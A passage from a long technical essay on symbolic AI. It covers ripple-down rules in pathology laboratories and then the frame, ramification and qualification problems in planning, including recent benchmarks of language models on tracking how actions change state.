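| 3 | If rule 1 does not apply | Needs cooling | Chilled vehicle | 5 kg of vaccine |

The last row comes from a fourth parcel, 5 kg of vaccine. It is too light for rule 1, so the program never reaches rule 2 and chooses a van. The dispatcher has to enter the same reason again. In an ordinary rule base, one rule about cooling could have covered both parcels, but it might also have changed answers elsewhere that nobody thought to check. With ripple-down rules, a correction can only affect cases that reach the same point in the tree, but people have to repeat some corrections.

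Because a new rule is checked against only one stored case, another parcel that went through the same point last month and got the right answer may now get a different one. The slides also describe versions that check a new rule against several or all past cases, which protects more old answers but may take the specialist longer.

The check also works only while the stored answers remain correct. If the haulier buys stronger vans and raises the limit to 100 kg, the 90 kg of books should now go by van. A dispatcher who tries to correct the next identical box will find no feature that distinguishes it from the stored one, so the software needs a way to remove or update old cases. This problem would have come up constantly at DEC, where the products kept changing.

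### The laboratory records

PEIRS was the first ripple-down system in routine use. It added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, says that a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules for PEIRS, all but 200 of them after it went into use. A pathologist checked the comments before they went out.

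Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold the method to other laboratories. Its software might note that a patient's cholesterol has stayed high despite treatment, and suggest a larger dose and another test in four weeks. The most detailed figures cover seven rule bases at a large private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia. The program interpreted 6,302,456 cases there, and pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, an average of 77 seconds per rule.

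Rules for earlier expert systems took far longer. R1's first 750 rules took a little under one person-year of work, or up to two and a half hours each. PUFF, the lung-test program, took just under an hour of its specialist's time per rule, not counting the engineers' time.

However, these figures cover different amounts of work. McDermott's year included learning the field and designing the program. The 77 seconds are the time a pathologist takes to select the features that show what is wrong with a comment, after already spotting the problem. This time excludes reading reports, the few days of training, and connecting the software to the laboratory's computers, which *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* calls a major issue in any installation.

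Another record is more informative about upkeep because it covers eight years of one rule base, which grew to 3,000 rules. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The hours may have fallen partly because fewer mistakes remained. But if old rules had interfered with new ones, as they did in XCON, the hours should have risen at some point.

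All these figures come from people with an interest in the method. The 77 seconds figure is from the vendor's logs, and Paul Compton, who helped develop ripple-down rules, has a small shareholding in the company. Logs are a good record of how long pathologists spent adding rules, but they are poor evidence of whether the comments were right. The University of New South Wales slides give an error rate of 0.2 per cent but put a question mark after the word "error". If the figure comes from pathologists' corrections, it excludes any mistakes they missed. Laboratories using the software now send out more than 80 per cent of such reports without a human check, so fewer people are able to notice mistakes.

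### Why companies abandoned working systems

A rule base can also fall out of use while its rules are still good. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it or receive its comments.

In 1995 Gill published a survey of what had become of the first commercial expert systems. Gill traced an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, collecting detailed information on each by telephone. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

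Gill found that so many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because of poor technical performance or disappointing savings. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Gill did not compare these systems with ordinary business software from the same years, so the survey can't show that losing two-thirds of them was unusual.

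Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate, because the damage done when a developer leaves depends on whether anyone else can understand the rules. When DEC took over XCON from Carnegie Mellon, most of the new maintainers had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it alone. DEC later set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. A smaller company might well have abandoned the system and blamed staffing.

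Ripple-down rules need less training, but their adoption has depended on people who already knew the method. Such a person had promoted it in all but one of the industrial uses listed in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. This may help explain why a technique with such low reported costs did not spread further.

### From classifying cases to modelling actions

The laboratory results come from classification, where a pathologist can judge each comment as it appears and one patient's comment doesn't affect the next patient's. Planning is harder in both respects. If the parcel fails to reach London, the fault could be in *load*, *drive*, or the description of the initial state, and someone has to find out which.

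Correcting an operator also has wider effects. Suppose a truck runs out of fuel and an engineer makes fuel a precondition of *drive*. The planner can no longer solve any of the old delivery problems until someone adds fuel to their initial states, and longer journeys will need a new operator for refuelling. To discover this, the engineer would have to rerun the planner on a collection of old problems, because comparing the new precondition with one stored journey wouldn't reveal it.

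One could get closer to the laboratory setting by treating each predicted step as a case. The model predicts which facts will hold after an action, and a person or sensor checks the prediction. If a truck finds a bridge closed, the dispatcher adds an exception for that bridge without changing the predictions for other roads. But errors in a laboratory's rules don't affect which blood samples it receives, whereas a planner chooses routes because the model predicts that they will work. If the model lacks the exception and the bridge looks like a shortcut, the planner will repeatedly send trucks over it.

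The answers may also be harder to write. The company Erudine used ripple-down rules to reproduce the behaviour of old business software, some of which produced very complex results. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* speculates that putting these results together was a major task in itself, beyond picking out the features of a case. An operator's effects are usually simpler, but every change in the list still has to be right.

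The method looks better suited to choosing among ready-made plans, as most BDI agents do, with the situation as the case and the plan as the answer. YAWL, an open-source language for describing business processes, already uses ripple-down rules in a similar way, with separate trees for different decision points. The University of New South Wales slides list planning, configuration and resource allocation among the tasks researchers have tried, but give no results for them.

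Shared terms cause trouble in any of these designs. One version of ripple-down rules lets users define a concept such as "too heavy" in its own tree and use it in other trees. Changing that definition can alter answers in every tree that uses the concept, which brings back the interactions the method was meant to prevent. A planning model depends on shared terms from the beginning, since *load*, *drive* and *unload* all use the predicate *at*.

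The goal itself needs much less upkeep. The formula at(parcel, London) stays correct when roads close or someone adds fuel to the model, because it contains neither. But its terms must keep the same meaning. If an engineer changes *at* to record depots instead of cities, the parcel can be in a London depot while the goal remains false.

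## The frame problem and what actions leave unchanged

A world model has to predict what an action leaves alone as well as what it changes. When a truck drives to London, the parcel on board keeps its colour and the other trucks stay where they are. In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that such facts do not follow from a logical description of the action, and named this the frame problem. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes it as a roadblock that work on planning and common-sense reasoning soon hit. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader question of how a mind finds the facts that matter without checking everything it knows.

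### Why the parcel's colour needs an axiom

McCarthy and Hayes worked in the situation calculus, a way of describing change in ordinary logic. A situation is the complete state of the world at one moment, and every fluent takes a situation as its last argument. In the notation of most later authors, do(a, s) is the situation that results from carrying out action a in situation s. The effect of driving looks like this:

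At(t, x, s) ∧ Road(x, y) → At(t, y, do(drive(t, x, y), s))

Suppose that in the initial situation, S₀, the truck is in Paris with a red parcel on board. The axiom implies that the truck is in London after the drive. It implies nothing about the parcel's colour, because S₀ and the situation after the drive are separate objects and no axiom links the colours in one to the colours in the other. A world in which parcels turn blue whenever a truck moves would satisfy the axiom equally well. To rule it out, someone has to add a frame axiom:

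Colour(p, c, s) → Colour(p, c, do(drive(t, x, y), s))

The gap affects goals too. Suppose the parcel has to be in London and the truck back in Paris. Unloading the parcel in London achieves the first half of the goal, but a program needs another frame axiom to prove that the parcel is still there when the truck gets back. McCarthy and Hayes had the same problem when they tried to prove that looking up a number and dialling it would start a conversation. They had to add the assumption that people who own a telephone still have it after using the phone book.

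A model with 50 actions and 200 fluents has 50 × 200 = 10,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes four fluents, 200 pairs need effect axioms and the other 9,800 need frame axioms. *Actions and Change*, a set of lecture slides, counts two frame axioms for each such pair, one stating that a true fluent stays true and one stating that a false fluent stays false. The modeller would therefore write 19,600 frame axioms for 200 effects, and a new action could require up to 400 more.

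Using the axioms also takes time. To show that the parcel is still red after a 20-step plan, a program has to apply 20 frame axioms in turn, then do the same for every other fluent it needs.

*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) attributes the frame problem to how people encode actions, not to which fluents they choose. If so, a better notation should remove it.

### The STRIPS convention

STRIPS had such a notation by 1970. Its operators list only what changes, and the program leaves every other fact in its database as it was. Under this convention, the model with 50 actions needs about 200 entries in its add and delete lists and no frame axioms. Persistence also takes almost no computing time, because the program does nothing to the unlisted facts.

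STRIPS achieves this with a procedure that updates a database, rather than a formula stating that facts persist. *Actions and Change* explains that the program keeps one current state and cannot reason about actions in general. It can find a plan that delivers the parcel, but it cannot prove that no sequence of actions would ever put one parcel in two cities. Researchers who wanted such proofs, or wanted to reason about the past or partly known situations, still needed a solution within logic.

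### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

An obvious solution is a general rule that facts persist unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The obstacle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, is that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a formula never removes an earlier conclusion. For example, moving an object usually doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. If a modeller writes a rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and later adds the fact about the paint, the two contradict each other.

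McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a form of reasoning by default, which he applied to the problem in 1986:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Abnormal(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

A fluent f persists through action a unless the combination is abnormal, and one considers only the models that keep abnormalities to a minimum. The following year Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who wrote R1) published a simple case in which this goes wrong. A turkey named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots, and a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred. Two models fit the axioms:

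| Moment | Expected model: Fred | Expected model: gun | Rival model: Fred | Rival model: gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | alive | unloaded | alive | unloaded |
| After loading | alive | loaded | alive | loaded |
| After waiting | alive | loaded | alive | unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | loaded | alive | unloaded |

In the rival model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait without any cause. This is an abnormality, but it prevents a later one, Fred's death. Each model therefore contains two changes, so minimising change gives no reason to prefer the expected model.

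Choosing the model with the fewest changes can give the wrong answer about a delivery. Suppose somebody loads a parcel into a truck, waits and unloads it. In the expected model there are three changes, because the parcel enters the truck, leaves it and becomes delivered. If the parcel instead vanishes from the truck during the wait, unloading has no effect and there are only two changes. Someone choosing the model with the fewest changes would therefore conclude that the parcel had vanished.

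### Reiter's successor state axioms

Ray Reiter's solution collects, for each fluent, everything that can make it true or false. It assumes that the modeller's list of causes is complete and combines them into a successor state axiom:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

Here P gives the conditions under which action a makes F true, and N those under which it makes F false. So F holds after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action does not make it false. *Actions and Change* gives an example about broken objects. Applied to a parcel p, and without its extra case for exploding bombs, the axiom comes to this:

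Broken(p, do(a, s)) ≡ (Fragile(p) ∧ a = drop(p)) ∨ (Broken(p, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(p))

Under the axiom, a parcel is broken after an action *a* if and only if it is fragile and *a* was dropping it, or it was already broken and *a* was not repairing it. If *a* is *drive* and the parcel was intact, neither condition holds, so the parcel stays intact even though the axiom does not mention driving.

The method also handles the Fred example. No action in the story unloads the gun, so the axiom for Loaded is Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ Loaded(s). The gun therefore stays loaded during the wait, which rules out the rival model.

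With Reiter's method, the model with 50 actions and 200 fluents needs 200 successor state axioms, 50 precondition axioms, and routine statements that actions with different names are different actions. The axioms stay short if few actions affect each fluent. The method requires every action to have a definite outcome, and researchers had to extend such solutions to cover chance, continuous change and simultaneous actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved.

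Under the completeness assumption, an omission from the model can lead to a false prediction, and STRIPS has the same problem. Suppose the modeller forgets that a parcel can break when a truck brakes hard. Effect axioms alone would leave open whether the parcel is intact after hard braking, but with a successor state axiom, one can prove that it is, even if it has broken.

### Indirect effects

Listing every change is harder when one change brings about others. If someone carries a briefcase into the room, the pen inside comes too. AI researchers call this the ramification problem. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) describes stating all such interdependent effects explicitly as a huge task.

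In STRIPS, the modeller has to write an action's indirect effects into its operator. The operator for moving a block off another must also mark the lower block as clear, and in the PDDL briefcase example, the operator for moving the briefcase needed an extra clause to move its contents. Suppose 10 of the 50 actions move a vehicle or container, and six facts about a parcel depend on where it is, such as its city and its customs zone. The modeller then has to write 60 indirect effects, and adding a seventh fact would mean editing all 10 operators.

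Six general rules could replace these, but they would have to specify which facts depend on which. One rule might state that a pen in a briefcase is always where the briefcase is. If someone takes the briefcase from home to the office, the rule holds if the pen comes along, but it also holds if the pen falls out and stays at home. Each outcome adds one change to the briefcase's move, so counting changes doesn't rule out the second, as in the Yale problem.

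*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), which deals with the software around AI agents, does this by dividing fluents into two kinds. Basic fluents persist until something changes them, while fixed laws determine the value of each defined fluent afresh in every state. For example, a basic fluent records whether an agent has registered a tool, and a defined fluent records whether the tool is ready for use. In the parcel example, *in* could be basic and a loaded parcel's city could be defined as the truck's city. A parcel in a warehouse isn't in a truck, so the modeller would also need a basic fluent for where somebody last put it down. This would reduce the 60 effects to a few rules, but the modeller would have to think more about the vocabulary.

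### The relevance debate

Daniel Dennett gave the frame problem its wider meaning in 1978, when he asked how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly accurate as it acts. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The cup's location has changed and the room temperature has not, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. A robot with as many beliefs as a person could hardly check them all every time it moved an arm.

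Most symbolic programs update the few facts expected to change and leave the rest alone, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. With this strategy, the robot in the example would overlook the spoon. Fodor objected that the robot can never know that it has finished revising its beliefs, and he compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

Checking only the relevant facts does not solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now bare. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the task would need further rules about which features of the situation to look at, and so on without end. Fodor added that almost any belief can turn out to be relevant. Fast search does not meet this objection. A search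 engine can instantly find pages that mention both bananas and mandolins, but only after somebody thinks of combining the two.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that actions leave most facts unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so flicking the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This effect can be written in one line of logic, but it shows that assuming facts persist works well only with a suitable vocabulary. If a planning model contained the predicate "in the same city as truck 7", driving the truck from Paris to London could change it for every object in both cities.

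McDermott's 1987 reply, "We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem", argued that people also overlook consequences, as novice chess players do constantly, so a program that sometimes misses one is no worse in principle than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that researchers who only want useful programs can ignore the philosophers' objections. For example, a delivery planner has 200 fluents because somebody decided that those 200 matter, and the program never has to look for others.

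This reply works for the delivery planner, but it leaves the modeller to judge relevance and offers little to anyone who hoped symbolic methods would lead to general intelligence. Fodor answered that human fallibility doesn't explain how people decide what to consider and what to ignore. He has a point, though his demand that a robot know when it has revised every belief is too strict, since no person could meet it. A theory should explain how people pick the right facts most of the time.

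### How learned models keep facts unchanged

Many learned world models contain a hand-written rule that facts persist unless an action changes them. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), a network learns to estimate which role each predicate plays in an action, such as ADD for *holding(A)* when a robot picks up block A. The usual STRIPS rule, supplied by the researchers, then computes the next state by applying the action's effects and leaving everything else unchanged.

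*On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) describes two designs for a network that works with numerical encodings of states. One predicts the whole next state, so it must reproduce every unchanged fact. The other predicts only a difference, which the program adds to the current state. In both designs, the program then chooses the state closest to the prediction among those the PDDL operators allow. A bad prediction may therefore lead to a poor action, but it can't alter facts that the operators leave unchanged, such as the colour of a parcel.

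An ordinary language model has no built-in rule of this kind. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how such models follow objects that people put into boxes, move or remove. They found that the models gather the relevant statements all at once when the question becomes clear, rather than updating a picture of the world after each event. This makes persistence easy, because an old statement stays in the text until the model uses it. Detecting that a later event has cancelled the statement is harder. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle removal with a fragile mechanism that suppresses the removed object everywhere, and used this finding to correctly predict several kinds of mistake.

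Written reasoning can help a model avoid acting on outdated facts. In an experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B managed files that could be locked or unlocked, and an announcement reversed the lock on one of them. Without written reasoning, the model moved that file in 17 cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked, as if the announcement had never been made. With written reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. The researchers then swapped the reasoning between the locked and unlocked versions of each case, and the model moved the file in 39 locked cases and 4 unlocked ones. It was acting on the state it had written down, even when the record of events contradicted it.

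### Testing language models on effects and non-effects

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) turned eight domains from planning competitions into 3,498 test questions in English. A planner produced sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and a logic program worked out the correct state after each. For example, a model might have to list everything true of a ball after 19 actions. On questions with free-form answers, GPT-4o's average score fell only from 60 per cent after one action to 57 per cent after 19.

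The language models' accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer for facts that no action can change, such as which places are connected, but stayed steady for facts that actions change directly. A STRIPS program easily handles the unchanging facts. Handa and colleagues suggest that the language models failed to account for them because they did not appear in any action in the story.

Indirect effects were much harder. The researchers added new ones to the domains, such as a rule that a block is stable when it is clear and on the table. GPT-4o got none of the free-form questions about these effects right, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 18.4 per cent. The published standard errors imply that this was 7 correct answers out of 38, a sample far too small for a precise comparison. On true-or-false questions about indirect effects, o1-preview scored between 71 and 86 per cent,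 depending on the length of the sequence. GPT-4o often left the new facts out of its answers, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised the original versions of these well-known domains.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, found a number of wrong labels in this benchmark and corrected those they could identify, though they suspect there are more. They also tried updating the state one action at a time. A separate call to the language model handles each action and returns the state of every object. This usually helped GPT-4o, with one large exception among the results below:

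| Domain and task | GPT-4o asked directly | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Depots, full state | 74% | 95% |
| Mystery, effects of an action | 46% | 91% |
| Satellite, effects of an action | 79% | 100% |
| Visitall, full state | 80% | 53% |

In Visitall a robot moves around a grid, and the initial state lists every connection between squares. Wu and Liu think this long list made it hard for the model to find and update the relevant facts. The model may also have had more chances to miscopy something that never changes, since the method returns the state of every object at each step. Elsewhere, Wu and Liu saw unrelated objects change state after an action, which they link to the frame problem. In another case, the model put a block on the table but failed to mark the block that had been underneath as clear, which is a ramification error. Some models also invented preconditions, a mistake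 related to the qualification problem.

Newer models do better. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a harder benchmark with 130 questions per task. Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, correctly predicted the result of an action 76 per cent of the time when it reasoned in writing, and 82 per cent when it also had notes from earlier attempts. Accuracy rose with model size. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the Qwen3.5 models to judge whether a proposed answer was right. On questions about the result of an action, the classifier was right 88 per cent of the time. In 45 per cent of cases, it was right and the model's own judgement was wrong. The activations evidently contained information about the next state that the models did not use in their judgements.

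Worlds that change on their own are harder still. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six simulated worlds with other characters and ongoing processes, asking which recorded values would change and to what. The scoring penalised both missed and invented changes, and a perfect score was 1. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored between 0.41 and 0.52 when predicting changes up to their next decision, but only 0.14 to 0.16 when predicting the course of a whole proposed plan. A rule that everything persists would not have helped much, because processes such as a tank filling continue while nobody acts.

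A forecast that nothing changes is still a useful minimum standard. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) uses it to judge predictions of temperature and carbon dioxide in a building five minutes ahead. GPT-5 had smaller errors than the no-change forecast even with minimal reasoning, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b had larger errors.

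Some developers have a language model write its own rules about what actions do. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system in which a language model predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens. The model turns its mistakes into written rules, each with a score that rises or falls as later observations support or contradict it, and uses only the rules with a positive score. Such a rule could state that something stays unchanged, as a frame axiom does. The benefit is uncertain. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested WorldEvolver on simulated household tasks. It helped one of three language models and made the other two less successful than an agent without it. Their own system reuses its rules and did much better, but it also compares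 several possible actions before each step, so the rules may explain little of the improvement.

Most of these tests used small models or models from 2024, so they probably underestimate the best current models. The planning results of Corrêa and colleagues are better evidence about the best models, since the strongest ones they tested wrote valid plans for most of the new tasks. To write a valid plan, a model must account for what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, at least where later steps depend on those facts.

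### What each version explains about the decline

The representational version of the frame problem explains little of the decline in symbolic planning. STRIPS avoided it about thirty years before knowledge-based systems lost ground in AI research, and the planners in the 1998 competition used the same convention. It mattered more to logicians, who worked on it heavily in the late 1980s and early 1990s and may have neglected other problems because of it. As a cause of the decline, it was contingent, because better methods could remove it. Modellers still have to list the effects of actions, especially the indirect ones, but that is part of the general work of knowledge engineering. Learned models without a built-in rule of persistence have reintroduced errors that STRIPS never made.

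The relevance version is a more plausible reason for abandoning symbolic methods as a route to general intelligence. A hand-built model can't use a fact its builders left out, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in an open world. A language model has been trained on text about cups and spoons in many settings and may take the spoon into account unprompted. If Tang and colleagues are right that it gathers the relevant facts only when a question comes up, it also doesn't have to work out after every action which beliefs to revise.

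Some evidence suggests that such models can ignore irrelevant information. Huang and colleagues padded questions about which states a planner could reach with unrelated text, and accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3.5-27B had trouble rejecting false information about the planning problem, however. Its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when they added a plausible but false list of reachable states instead of the unrelated text.

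In Fodor's strict form, the frame problem is fundamental and applies to learned systems too, because no finite system can guarantee that it has considered everything relevant. Learned systems still have an advantage, because nobody has to choose all the relevant facts for them in advance.

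## The qualification problem and the conditions left unstated

A planning operator implies that an action will succeed whenever its stated preconditions hold, which is never quite true of real actions. John McCarthy named this the qualification problem in 1977. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a rule that people can cross a river by boat, which is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. If someone adds those exceptions to the rule, a critic will probably raise another, such as a passing hawk dropping something into a diesel boat's exhaust.

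The standard example is a car that won't start because somebody has put a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith (1988), in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit it to McCarthy. A modeller could make "no potato in the tailpipe" a precondition of starting the engine, but a planner would then have to confirm this before every journey. Even a driver who looks can't be certain, because someone could block the pipe while the driver walks round to the door, as Thielscher (1996) points out in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*.

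Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties that the example combines. The model's vocabulary may be unable to describe some obstacles. Even if it can describe them all, there may be too many to list. And even with a complete list, a program may not have time to check it for every action it considers. Ginsberg and Smith worked on the second and third difficulties, but not the first.

### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

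People assume that a boat or a car works unless something suggests otherwise. McCarthy wanted programs to do the same, and proposed circumscription for this purpose before applying it to the frame problem. In its 1980 form, which McCarthy set out in *Circumscription*, the rule for a predicate P and some facts A about it is:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ is any property, and A(Φ) means that the facts are still true with Φ in place of P. If A(Φ) holds and everything with the property Φ also has P, then nothing else has P.

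Suppose the only fact given is that a leak prevents anyone from using the boat, written Prevents(leak). Let Φ be the property of being that leak. Φ fits this fact, so the rule implies that the leak is the only obstacle. If someone adds that missing oars also prevent anyone from using the boat, Φ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows.

McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, mostly used the method to minimise abnormality. For the car, the axioms could look like this:

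Poss(start, s) ≡ ¬Running(s) ∧ ¬Ab(start, s)

Potato(s) → Ab(start, s)

Under the axioms, the engine can be started if it isn't already running and nothing is abnormal about starting it. As with the frame problem, only the models with the fewest abnormalities count. If nobody has mentioned a potato in the tailpipe, it follows that the car will start. If it doesn't start, the observation doesn't contradict the axioms, because something else may be abnormal.

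McCarthy illustrates the need for such a rule with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-person boat. A solver suggests using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then a helicopter and a winged horse. He objects to the intended solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. Circumscription excludes all of these because nothing in the puzzle or in common knowledge implies that they exist. McCarthy adds that someone at a real river should treat the absence of such things as a conjecture.

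### Anomalous models and Thielscher's repair

Minimising abnormality goes wrong when one action causes another to fail. Vladimir Lifschitz discovered this in 1987. In Thielscher's version, someone puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Either action could fail for some abnormal reason; the potato, for example, might be too heavy to lift.

| | Expected model | Rival model |
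|---|---|---|
| Putting the potato in | succeeds | fails, potato too heavy |
| Starting the engine | fails, pipe blocked | succeeds |
| Abnormalities | 1 | 1 |

Both models are minimal, so a program can't predict that the car will fail to start. The model in which the car starts resembles the one in the Yale shooting problem in which the gun unloads itself. In another version of the problem, which Thielscher analyses in *The Qualification Problem*, a robot can move a block or glue it to the table. No action is possible in every minimal model, so the robot can't rely on any action.

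Thielscher's repair distinguishes abnormalities that have a cause from those that don't. It treats "abnormal" as a fluent, and works like this:

1. At the start, nothing is abnormal unless the known facts imply it.
2. Actions can make things abnormal through their effects. A potato in the pipe clogs it, and a clogged pipe makes starting the engine abnormal.
3. Outside events can also make something abnormal, but the program assumes that they haven't unless an observation shows otherwise.
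4. Anything abnormal stays that way until something changes it.

Nothing in the story makes the potato too heavy, so it goes in and the car fails to start. The method rules out the rival model because that model requires an abnormality without a cause. The method depends on a solution to the ramification problem, since the blocked engine is an indirect effect of moving the potato.

Yoav Shoham had suggested the simpler remedy of assuming that abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the potato, but Thielscher objects that it can't handle actions with uncertain results. If a driver parks on a street where somebody sometimes puts potatoes in tailpipes, a program should not conclude that the car will start, and Thielscher's rules leave both outcomes open.

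They also help explain failures. If a robot can't move a block, the program infers that either the block is stuck or the gripper is broken, and the modeller can state which is more likely. Thielscher adds a category for accidents. If the robot drops a block once, the program assumes bad luck and predicts that another attempt will work. After a second drop, it concludes that something is wrong with the block.

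Thielscher and a colleague used the method to control robots. But it doesn't let a program reason about an action without considering every possible obstacle, a computational problem Thielscher leaves open. Someone also has to write down what can cause each abnormality.

Ginsberg and Smith had shortened that list by using general constraints. The constraint that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust covers potatoes, snow and rags. Similarly, the constraint that no two blocks can be in the same place replaces 9,900 entries recording that each of 100 blocks is in the way of the other 99. But when the key is turned, the engine might fail to start or it might blow the potato out of the pipe, and the constraint alone doesn't determine which will happen. The modeller therefore has to specify which constraints can block which actions. Neither method covers an obstacle that the model has no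 terms for, such as a port strike in the truck domain.

### Monitoring, replanning and probabilities

Engineers usually deal with unexpected failures by having the program check the result of each step and plan again if it is wrong, as Shakey's monitor did. If a truck sets out for London and gets no further than Calais, the program records that the truck is in Calais and makes a new plan from there, without having to identify what went wrong.

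FF-Replan, a program by Yoon, Fern and Givan, won the probabilistic track of the 2004 planning competition by ignoring the probabilities. It planned as if each action had only one possible outcome, and replanned whenever something else happened. In *Probabilistic Planning vs Replanning* (2007), Little and Thiébaux objected that many competition problems were a poor test because a planner could easily recover from a bad outcome.

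Replanning can't fix an irreversible mistake. Suppose a mountain pass takes two hours and a motorway three, and a truck that breaks down on the pass can't be recovered. A program that plans for the expected outcome will always choose the pass. Replanning also works only if the program notices the failure, and a sensor that reports only the truck's position won't show that the parcel has got wet. If the program doesn't learn why a gate failed to open, it may keep sending the truck back to the same gate. Thielscher's rule about accidents would stop this after the second attempt.

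Adding probabilities lets a planner avoid the pass in advance. In PPDDL, a 2004 extension of PDDL, the operator *drive* could succeed 98 per cent of the time and otherwise leave the truck where it was. McCarthy had argued that probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges and sea monsters, let alone estimate their chances. His argument is convincing for a situation nobody has met before, but a haulier with years of records can count late deliveries without listing the reasons for them.

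The reasons for failure still matter when failures are connected. If each attempt fails independently 2 per cent of the time, three attempts on the same day will all fail 8 times in a million. If half the failures come from strikes that last all day, the figure is about 1 in 100. To calculate this correctly, somebody has to include strikes in the model, and old records may not predict next year's strikes.

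The qualification problem is fundamental, and it affects learned models too. But it does little to explain why planners declined in settings where people notice failures quickly and can fix them easily. It did more to weaken the hope that a robot could deduce how to act safely in an unfamiliar place from stated facts alone.

### Goals that leave things out

Goals also leave conditions unstated. Suppose a truck in Paris is carrying two crates to a depot in London when somebody asks for an urgent parcel to go there too. The parcel needs the space the crates take up, and the goal is at(parcel, depot). The shortest plan is to leave both crates in the street, load the parcel, drive to the depot and unload it. A plan that takes a rough track to save an hour, and breaks the parcel's contents, would also satisfy the goal.

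A monitor can detect that an operator is missing a precondition, because the action fails and the state differs from the prediction. But it won't detect a condition missing from a goal, because everything goes as predicted and the program reports success.

Assuming that nothing unusual is going on helps with obstacles, but not with conditions left out of the goal. Most obstacles, such as a potato in the tailpipe, are rare, so a planner that ignores them will usually be right. But a planner looks for the shortest plan it can find, and it can often save steps by sacrificing something the goal doesn't mention. Because operators leave unlisted facts unchanged, the planner can predict that the crates will stay in the street, but it has no reason to keep them out.

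### What PDDL3 can add

Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long extended the standard notation in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (2005), for the following year's planning competition. PDDL3 lets a modeller restrict the whole course of a plan as well as its final state. This matters for a vaccine that has to stay cold throughout the journey, since a plan could let it warm up and then chill it again before delivery. PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may break at a price. For the crates, one could write:

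```
(:goal (and (at parcel depot)
            (preference a (at crate-a depot))
            (preference b (at crate-b depot))))
(:constraints (always (not (damaged parcel))))
(:metric minimize (+ (steps)
                     (* 2 (is-violated a))
                     (* 2 (is-violated b))))
```

The damage constraint is absolute. The last part adds up the cost of a plan, where *steps* is a counter that every operator increases by one, and each crate that doesn't reach the depot costs 2. The choice of plan depends on that weight:

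| Plan | Steps | Cost at weight 0.5 | Cost at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both crates in Paris and take the parcel | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Deliver the crates, then come back for the parcel | 7 | 7 | 7 |

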